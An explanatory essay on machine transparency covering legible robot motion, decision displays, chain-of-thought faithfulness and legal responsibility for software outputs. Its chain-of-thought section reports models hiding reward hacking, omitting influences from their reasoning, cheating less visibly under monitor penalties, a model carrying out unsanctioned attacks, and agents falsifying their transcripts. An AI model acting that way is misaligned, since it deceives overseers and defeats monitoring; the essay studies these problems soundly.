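Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that roboticists had been confusing predictability with legibility. Motion is predictable if it matches what a watcher who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets a watcher who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot reaches for the right-hand of two cups on a table, a direct reach is more predictable, but swinging out to the right is more legible. If there were only one cup, the direct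 reach would be both predictable and legible.

A robot that is to move legibly needs a model of what the watcher will infer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assumed that she expects the robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, which could simply be its length. After the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the watcher gives to a goal G is:

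P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−cost of path so far − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start, S. P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. The fraction depends on how much extra cost the robot would have incurred by coming this way if G were its goal. The greater that extra cost, the less likely G is.

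Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and the robot has followed a path that cost 4:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the path so far | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest remaining cost | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Total by this route | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Wasted cost | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| exp(−wasted cost) | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Probability | 73% | 27% |

The last row divides each value in the row above by their sum, so A gets 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30), or about 73%.

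If the robot had instead travelled the same distance of 4 straight towards A, it would have had 6.0 left to A and 6.3 to B. Its route would have been no longer than necessary if it was going to A and only 0.3 longer if it was going to B, so the watcher would give A a probability of about 57%. The detour of 0.2 raises her confidence in A from 57% to 73%.

The legibility score is the average probability that the watcher gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part:

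legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration. In a ten-second reach, the first second counts about six times as much as the ninth. Their planner starts with the direct path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The resulting paths exaggerate the movement away from the other object, as an animator might, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

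### How well people read legible motion

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Each reached for one of two nearby targets by a direct or an exaggerated path. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came. Scores averaged 6.75 for exaggerated paths and 5.73 for direct ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random times. The difference was statistically reliable but small: the type of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores.

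Other participants knew the goal, imagined the path and then rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. Overall, the direct path scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this did not hold for HERB. Five more people, asked how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object to help grasp the right one.

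This is a serious difficulty for the method, because the formula works only if the robot and the observer have the same idea of an efficient path. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, make the same point about whole plans, such as the order in which a robot does its tasks. A plan is legible only within the observer's model of the robot, which may differ from the model the robot plans with. The robot therefore needs to estimate what the observer believes about it.

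The formula also doesn't limit exaggeration. With two goals, the planner can keep raising the score by swinging the path wider, even after a real watcher would suspect that the robot was broken or doing something else entirely. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the best cost limit by showing each of 297 people one of seven videos of a dot. One video showed the direct path, and the others used limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Scores rose up to a limit of 40, then levelled off. The researchers had expected scores to fall at higher limits, but they did not fall significantly even at 320. However, people who saw the widest path tended to guess at once or wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

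The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with a limit of 40 were more confident in their correct guesses than those who saw it with a limit of 320. The second group was also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target. Exaggeration therefore began to confuse people somewhere between these limits, but the follow-up tested no limits in between, and the numbers apply only to that scene.

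### Working beside a robot

Working with a robot is harder than watching one on video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues asked 18 people to fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for. With each participant, the robot used three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional", which reaches the goal without hitting anything but can twist about on the way.

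People identified the right cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion when the cups were close together, but there was no difference when the cups were far apart. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible version. The improvement in total task time was not statistically significant, partly because some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure.

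Functional motion did much worse, but the comparison was harsh because the researchers had picked the least legible of several paths that the planner produced. Some participants read intentions into the path's twists. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it had "tricked me". The robot was doing neither, as the planner had found the path by trying random arm positions. The fastest person with functional motion had noticed that the cups always came in the same order, so he did not need to read the arm's movement.

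Dragan and colleagues also found that people's opinions of a motion were a poor guide to how they had expected the machine to move. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some described it as direct. But when 16 other people watched videos with no task to coordinate, about 70% chose the predictable motion as the one they expected. The original participants seem to have decided that the motion they found easy to work with was also the one they would have expected.

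### A robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor rarely cares where it will end up, but she needs to know on which side it will pass her. For such encounters, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, questioned the assumption behind the early tests that a watcher wants to know the robot's destination.

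They had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. The robot used five ways of moving, one in each trial. To measure how early each encounter was resolved, the researchers calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They then found how long before the closest point this predicted gap had settled at 0.8 metres or more:

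| What the robot signalled | Gap settled before closest point (seconds) | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| A passing side picked at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

The robot that signalled its destination did worst. A robot shows most clearly that it is going to the far end of a corridor by driving straight towards it, but this doesn't show which side it will pass people on. Participants complained that it ignored their location and took the path they were already on. The planner had correctly made the robot's destination clear, but people in the hallway needed to know the passing side.

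The robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, so it is hard to tell how much people gained from reading the robot and how much from it simply moving aside. The random version helps a little to separate the two, because it did not choose its side to suit the person and still settled encounters about a second earlier than the robot that signalled nothing. But people rated these two robots as equally competent. When Goyal and colleagues asked whether participants could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between any of the five robots.

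In a second study, 45 other people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The gap between person and robot settled 2.35 seconds before their closest point when the robot signalled the side on which they were starting to pass, compared with 0.81 seconds when it signalled nothing. The distracted participants rated the robots about the same, so legible motion may help people who do not notice it. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace, and met one person at a time, so the results could be quite different on a busy pavement.

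Legible motion can also show a user that a machine has misunderstood her. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, ordinary help does not show which one the robot has guessed. When the arm moves distinctly towards the tissue, she can release the joystick if the guess is right or correct it at once if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this with 20 people in a simulation and 15 using a real arm, and reported that users understood the robot's guess better and put less effort into steering.

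### A live display of the robot's decisions

A robot's movements can show its goal, but they are a poor way to show why it has suddenly stopped or started flashing its lights. Another approach is to display the robot's decisions on a screen.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested this with R5, a small tracked robot that searches for people. Its program has six "drives", or possible goals, in order of priority:

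1. Sleep for a while to save the battery.
2. Protect the motors if they are straining.
3. Scan ahead whenever the robot is moving.
4. Check whether a source of heat is a human.
5. Back away from a nearby obstacle.
6. Roam.

Most of the rules behind the robot's behaviour would be hard to guess from watching it. Each drive has conditions that activate it, and an urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. Sleep starts with a very low priority that rises over time, and the robot sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the middle of a room. When the robot detects heat, it moves and flashes coloured lights to encourage anyone nearby to walk around, because movement helps its sensor confirm that someone is there.

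The display showed the drives as labelled boxes and highlighted whichever one was active. The researchers did not explain it. In the first experiment, 45 people in two groups watched a five-minute video of the robot, and only one group's video included the display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, while the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

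Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. A researcher who did not know which group each participant was in scored each answer zero, one or two.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
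| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence rating (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised the average accuracy score by more than 80% in both experiments, even though nobody had explained it. People still missed a great deal. In the video experiment, the group with the display scored a little over half of the six possible points. The live experiment added a question about why the robot stopped with its lights off, which only six of the 55 visitors answered correctly. This question should have raised the maximum score to eight, but the published table still lists it as six.

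Some participants with degrees in science or technology made elaborate mistakes. They thought the robot was making a three-dimensional map, looking for certain colours, or trying to work out how to complete an abstract picture that happened to be in view. One wondered whether it was going to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues concluded that people without an accurate model of the robot build a plausible story from its surroundings and what they already know about robots.

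In the video groups, about as many people said they understood the robot's objective without the display as with it, but those without it gave much less accurate descriptions. People who saw the display in the video were also more likely to say the robot was thinking, though this effect was much weaker with the live robot. The researchers had expected the display to make the robot seem more like a machine.

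The gain may partly come from the labels, because someone who reads a box about detecting a human already has most of the answer to a question about the robot's task. Participants also only explained what the robot had done and did not have to predict what it would do next, so the experiments cannot show whether the display would help a bystander decide where to walk.

A label can mislead even when the display works correctly. R5 detects heat rather than humans, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could set off the same behaviour. An observer who saw the drive light up would know which part of the program was active but might wrongly conclude that the robot had found a person.

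Where a screen is impractical, a robot can speak its decisions aloud. Wortham and Rogers tested this in *The Muttering Robot*, and in initial experiments it improved understanding about as much as the display did. Such tools can also help the people who build robots. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson write in *Robot transparency* that designers have difficulty decoding their own robots' behaviour just by observing it.

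All of this depends on the robot having a short list of drives with meaningful names. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no such list to display.

### What a language model writes about itself

A language model can at least produce words about its own behaviour. Its chain of thought looks like R5's display turned into prose, but the two have different connections to what the machine does. R5's planner selects the action and reports the selection to the screen. A language model writes its chain of thought as it writes everything else, and its answer can depend on the request directly as well as on that text:

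answer = f(request, chain of thought)

A chain of thought is faithful if it includes what influenced the model's answer. Something in the request can influence the answer directly, without going through the chain of thought, so the model can leave it out and still give the same answer. Training that rewards only correct answers does not require faithfulness.

An explanation that the model gives afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it comes too late to have caused the action. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the correct answer, 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is the method taught in schools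 and not the one they had found in the network.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not necessarily more complete.

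Researchers trained models in artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring let the models earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and others tested models without hints by asking them pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and then the reverse. A model that argues for "yes" both times must be wrong once, and if it does so consistently, something other than its stated arguments is probably deciding the answer. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern at a rate of 13%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so at only 0.04%. The same Claude model had left out most of the hints in Anthropic's test. A model therefore has no single faithfulness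 rate, because the result depends heavily on what the test gives it a chance to omit.

Chains of thought can still be informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate steps, though a simple hint can affect an answer without any written working. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that were complicated to apply, and found that models then nearly always showed in their chain of thought that they were using them. This is encouraging for oversight, because a model is more likely to need written steps to carry out a long, difficult plan than to act on a small bias.

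In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI used one model to check another for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the other model's chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained a model with penalties for writing about cheating, it still cheated but eventually mentioned it less.

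In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well someone who reads a model's chain of thought can detect behaviour such as cheating, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model may need to write down less to do the same task, so a fall does not prove that the model is hiding anything, but the reader still learns less. Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations, so its overseers have good reason to want a reliable account of its reasoning.

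### Whether the signal is tied to the cause

The three methods differ most in what connects the thing an observer sees to the machine's action:

| Method | Connection to the action | How the observer can still be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | the planner calculates the path from the robot's goal | she has a different idea of an efficient path, or the goal rests on a mistake |
| Decision display | the program that selects the action also updates the display | a label suggests more than the program does |
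| Chain of thought | the model may use the text to reach its answer | something that influenced the answer is missing from the text |

R5's display has the strongest connection, but only because its designers wired it that way. A careless designer could have made it show the drive that was supposed to be active instead of the one that was active. Legible motion also depends on the designer's honesty. If someone gave the planner a decoy goal to signal, the same formula could lead a watcher to infer the wrong goal. Persiani and Hellström describe other researchers' planners, which can make a robot's goal clearer or more obscure, depending on whether the observer is a partner or an opponent.

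Even an honest signal shows only part of why a machine acts as it does. If the Cruise car in San Francisco had moved more legibly, people in the street might have seen sooner that it was pulling over, but they still could not have seen that its software had registered a side collision and lost track of the woman underneath.

People can't detect these gaps by asking themselves whether they understand the machine. Participants in the tea experiment thought the exaggerated path was the one they would have expected, and most of those who watched the R5 video without a display believed they knew what the robot was for. A fluent chain of thought could easily have the same effect on a reader. The way to check a signal is to change its suspected cause and see whether the signal changes too, as Chen, Benton and others did by adding hints. A pedestrian cannot do this with a delivery robot, and a user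 can rarely do it with an agent that has already finished its task.

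## Records, responsibility and public oversight

When a machine causes harm, someone has to decide who is responsible, even if nobody can fully explain what the machine did. Courts have often started by assuming that a computer does what its programmers told it to do. This assumption has worked fairly well for deciding who should pay, but treating it as a reason to believe that a computer's output is correct helped to convict hundreds of innocent people.

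### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether two companies' programs had made a binding contract that no person would have agreed to. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that worked almost without human involvement. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program, which copied prices from other exchanges. The program lost access to those prices and stopped placing new orders. Nobody noticed, because someone had switched off the relevant alert.
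2. Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange, so the supply of orders gradually ran down.
3. From the few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had included this so that the program would always have a price to work with.
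5. The programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin per ether or just under. The market rate was about 0.04.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other party knew it. But programs don't know anything, and the people involved learned of the trades only afterwards. The courts therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

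In a passage reproduced in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* (2019), the trial judge, Simon Thorley, called the programs deterministic and wrote that they "do and only do what they have been programmed to do". He compared them to a kitchen blender. If it matters what someone intended a blender to do, a court can ask the cook who filled it and switched it on. With trading software, he thought the court should ask what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant part.

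Most of the appeal judges agreed, but added that a court should also consider anything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trade. They asked two questions about the fallback price:

- Did Boonen know, or should he have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it?
- Was he trying to take advantage of such a mistake?

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had reduced the fallback price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual markets. Boonen knew that an empty order book would trigger the fallback price, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it and had not considered in detail how that might happen. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about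 a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

Lord Mance disagreed about the mistake. He wrote that the trial judge's approach would have required Boonen to have either "prophetic foresight" of these particular trades or a belief that every possible trade at that price would be a mistake. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked instead whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2 had seen this by 6:15 the next morning, when it sent Quoine a message that began "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would not have harmed anyone who had innocently relied on them.

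The majority found it artificial to imagine a person checking the trades, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Their rule gives traders more certainty, and it left the loss with the company whose error had led to the problem. Mance's test is closer to how the traders reacted when they saw the prices, but it would be harder to apply to a price 30% above the market, which could be a mistake or just a bad deal.

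### When nobody wrote the price

The majority defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. They then put this "another way", saying that the software does just what its programmer wrote and can't develop its own responses, but this is a different property. A trained neural network whose parameters no longer change can be deterministic in the first sense, although its developer may have no idea what price it will ask in an empty market.

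Suppose B2C2 had trained a network on years of trading data and rewarded it for profit. The network might have learned to ask extreme prices whenever orders were scarce, because this had occasionally been profitable in the data. Nobody would have chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could not ask anyone why they chose it. Boonen could truthfully have said that the possibility never occurred to him. The majority's test would then favour companies that know little about how their own software behaves.

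The rule about later knowledge would help in some cases. If an operator noticed that the network was profiting from other people's errors and left it running, a court could take that into account. A court could also decide that a careful developer should have tested the network in an empty market. But it would then be judging the developer's care in training and testing rather than his reasons for writing a particular line.

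Thorley expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to a trained network because it depends on the trade and the market rather than on what the programmer was thinking, but it would help only when the error was obvious from the result.

### An insurance policy that a computer revived

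The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit had used the same idea about computers nearly fifty years earlier, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst's car insurance policy had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy and told State Farm's local agent about the accident.

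The agent forwarded the payment without mentioning the accident or when he had received the cheque. State Farm's computer then issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. More than a month later, the company told Bockhorst that he was not covered.

State Farm argued that it had not knowingly given up its right to refuse, because the notice was the unavoidable result of a computer's processes. The court rejected this. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." Several employees, including a claims superintendent, had known about the accident by 6 October, four days before the notice went out, and the court treated their knowledge as the whole company's.

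The court meant that State Farm was responsible for what its employees had failed to enter. It could not have meant that the computer carried out the company's wishes, because nobody there had intended to insure an accident that had already happened. Holding the company responsible on that basis was sensible, and it didn't require anyone to have foreseen the notice.

The court's approach to knowledge could also be useful for trained models. One team may choose the training data, another may test the model and a third may handle complaints, so asking what a single programmer knew could miss most of what the company knew. But the facts in the State Farm case were unusually simple. State Farm could identify the two missing pieces of information and conceded that including the time of payment would have changed the result. When a language model gives harmful advice, there may be no missing entry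 to identify.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts have used a similar idea to decide whether a computer's output is good evidence. The rules have changed twice, as the UK government explained in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change them again.

Under section 69 of a 1984 Act, a prosecutor who relied on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The prosecution has to prove this only if the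 defence can show that the computer may have been malfunctioning.

The presumption is convenient, but "operating correctly" can mean either that the machine carried out its program without a fault or that the program gave the right answer. This is Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An accounting program with a mistake in it can run without a fault and still wrongly report that money is missing.

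The Post Office's Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, made it look as if money had disappeared from branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

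Subpostmasters could rebut the presumption in theory, but they had little to rebut it with. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a member of the House of Lords said that defendants had to explain to a jury what was wrong with Horizon when they could only point to the shortfalls. The Post Office could get information about the system through Fujitsu, but it had no corresponding duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

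A computer can also be right almost all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account out of 2,000. Suppose also that thefts cause a real shortfall in 40 accounts:

false shortfalls = 10,000 × 12 ÷ 2,000 = 60

share of shortfalls that are false = 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%

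Suppose accounting software is right about 99.95% of accounts, but 60% of the shortfalls it shows are false. Prosecutors look only at the accounts with shortfalls, so the software's general reliability is little evidence that a particular defendant's shortfall is real. The same problem arises whenever prosecutors select cases because a computer reported something unusual.

The total number of convictions was a warning. Mayer Brown compares the more than 900 convictions with 90 in the previous eleven years, an increase from about 8 a year to about 55. A sudden rise in theft among subpostmasters could explain this, but so could a fault in the new software. Each defendant saw only her own branch, so she was badly placed to argue from the total.

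Bringing back section 69 would not necessarily solve the problem. A witness could truthfully testify that the computer was running normally without knowing about a mistake in the program. A defendant would probably get more help from records of known faults, complaints from other users and changes to the software, because these could show that her shortfall had another cause.

In 2025 the UK government asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. It also warned in a press release that making prosecutors prove that any computer device works correctly could affect how quickly courts complete cases. This concern is reasonable for millions of routine records, but it is much weaker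 when a software-generated figure is the main evidence that a crime took place.

The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the government's page still listed no outcome, and the presumption remained in place. The government has made more progress on compensation. In *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reported that over 14,000 people had received a total of more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026. In October 2026 the government also announced an investigation into the software that the Post Office used before Horizon.

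### Responsibility without a full explanation

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may no longer argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

In its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its example of an attempt was a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to a funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline reportedly argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

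Business groups feared that the California bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law addresses much of this concern by still allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. The person suing must still prove her case.

Suppose an AI agent, asked to clear out one user's old files, permanently deletes a colleague's work from a shared folder, and the colleague sues the developer. The law affects the developer's possible replies differently:

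| Developer's reply | Allowed under the law? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to do this by itself." | no |
| "Another program deleted the files." | yes, as evidence about causation |
| "We tested it thoroughly, and nobody could have foreseen this." | yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The user switched off the confirmation step." | yes, as evidence about someone else's fault |

When an agent's behaviour is learned, a developer who cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously may make a similar argument, that its training produced a result no expert would have predicted. But the colleague's lawyers can then ask what tests the developer ran, what complaints it had received and whether it could have added a safeguard. Arguing that the agent acted by itself would have drawn attention away from those questions.

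A court could therefore find the developer careless without knowing which calculations led the agent to delete the files. This helps because a full explanation can be slow and expensive to obtain, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. But the colleague would have to show that the agent deleted her work, and she may be unable to do this without the agent's log, which AB 316 doesn't require anyone to keep.

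### Who answers for a traffic offence

A police officer who sees a driverless car make an illegal turn needs to know who is responsible, but doesn't need to know what the car's software calculated. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an apparently illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver.

From July 2026, AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, allows a police officer to send an autonomous car's manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. Unlike an ordinary fine, the notice matters because it informs the department, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

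A fine may persuade one human driver to be more careful, but thousands of driverless cars can run the same software and make the same mistake. Sending notices to a regulator makes sense for a fleet because the regulator can see a pattern across many cities that an officer at one junction cannot.

Other governments have assigned responsibility differently. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a person sitting in a self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes a company answerable to the regulator for that driving. The British government plans to put this system fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

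All these rules help people find out whom to complain about, but not why a car drove past a school bus or whether it will do so again. In Austin, part of the cause was a remote worker's mistaken reply, which no officer at the roadside could have seen.

### What recorders and crash reports contain

Most new cars already contain an event data recorder, which saves some information about a crash. US federal rules don't require manufacturers to install one, but they specify what any installed recorder must store. The basic list includes speed, throttle, braking, seat belts and airbags. A rule adopted in December 2024 extends the required record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the recording rate from 2 measurements a second to 10.

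Uber's software first detected the pedestrian in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second record would have started after that moment. A 20-second record would have covered it, but if it contained only speed and braking, it would have shown little more than a witness on the pavement could see.

The recorder might not have saved anything at all. Under the federal rules, it must save data if an airbag deploys or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, about 5 mph, within 0.15 seconds. A heavy car loses very little speed when it hits a person. If a 2,100-kilogram car travelling at 39 mph hits a pedestrian and bicycle weighing 80 kilograms together, and they move off at the same speed as the car, the car slows by:

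39 × 80 ÷ (2,100 + 80) ≈ 1.4 mph

This is well below the threshold. The rules were written for crashes that endanger the people inside a car, so they miss this kind of crash, even though a pedestrian's family may need a record of it.

Other records answer different questions:

| Record | What it contains | What it would have shown about a crash like Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | speed, throttle, braking, seat belts, airbags | that the car hardly slowed, if the recorder saved anything |
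| Recorder under UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | whether the system or the operator was in control |
| Crash report to NHTSA | time, place, injuries, whether the system was in use, and a description by the company | whatever the company wrote |
| Uber's own log | each object's class and predicted path, and the car's plan | why the software did not brake |

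Only Uber's log would have been enough to answer the question most people would ask, and none of the rules behind the other three records would have required such a log. California law comes closer, requiring manufacturers to store the automated system's sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision and keep them for three years. Engineers could run these data through the same version of the software to find out what it would have done. An outside investigator would need the company's help to do this, because the sensor data alone don't show how the software interpreted them.

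Crash reports depend on the company's honesty as well as its knowledge. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before it, and to report the most serious crashes within five days. Cruise's first reports about a crash in San Francisco did not mention that its car had dragged a woman, although some employees had learned this within hours. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

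The order also covers only crashes. If a driverless car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the order does not require a report, although a regulator trying to prevent injuries would want to know about it.

An AI agent with enough access can alter its own records. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. A log is much better evidence if a separate program writes it and the agent cannot change it.

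### Different explanations for different people

The IEEE 7001 standard is based on the fact that different groups of people need different information. The draft that Winfield and colleagues described sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, so a robot can score well for investigators and badly for bystanders. For users, the lower levels cover documents and training materials, and at higher levels the robot can answer "why" and "what if" questions. For accident investigators, the lower levels cover recordings of what the machine sensed and did, and higher levels add its decisions and the reasons for them.

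This fits the questions people ask better than a single requirement to be "transparent". It also prevents a company from treating a long technical file as an explanation for a pedestrian. But the standard is voluntary, and a buyer or regulator has to choose the level of transparency that a particular product must reach. For a delivery robot, a city might require a high level for investigators and a clear sign telling bystanders that the robot is driving itself and whom to call.

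A high level can also be hard to reach honestly when a neural network controls the robot, because the explanations the robot produces may leave out what influenced its action.

### What the EU requires, and when

The EU AI Act requires some of these records. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits.

| Duty | What it involves | Who gets the information |
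|---|---|---|
| Logs | the system automatically records events, and companies generally keep the logs for at least six months | the companies, and regulators who ask |
| Human oversight | a competent person can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it | the person overseeing it |
| Incident reports | the provider reports a serious incident, usually within 15 days | regulators |
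| Explanation | someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | the affected person |

Companies had expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant is unlikely to get much help from the Act's right to an explanation.

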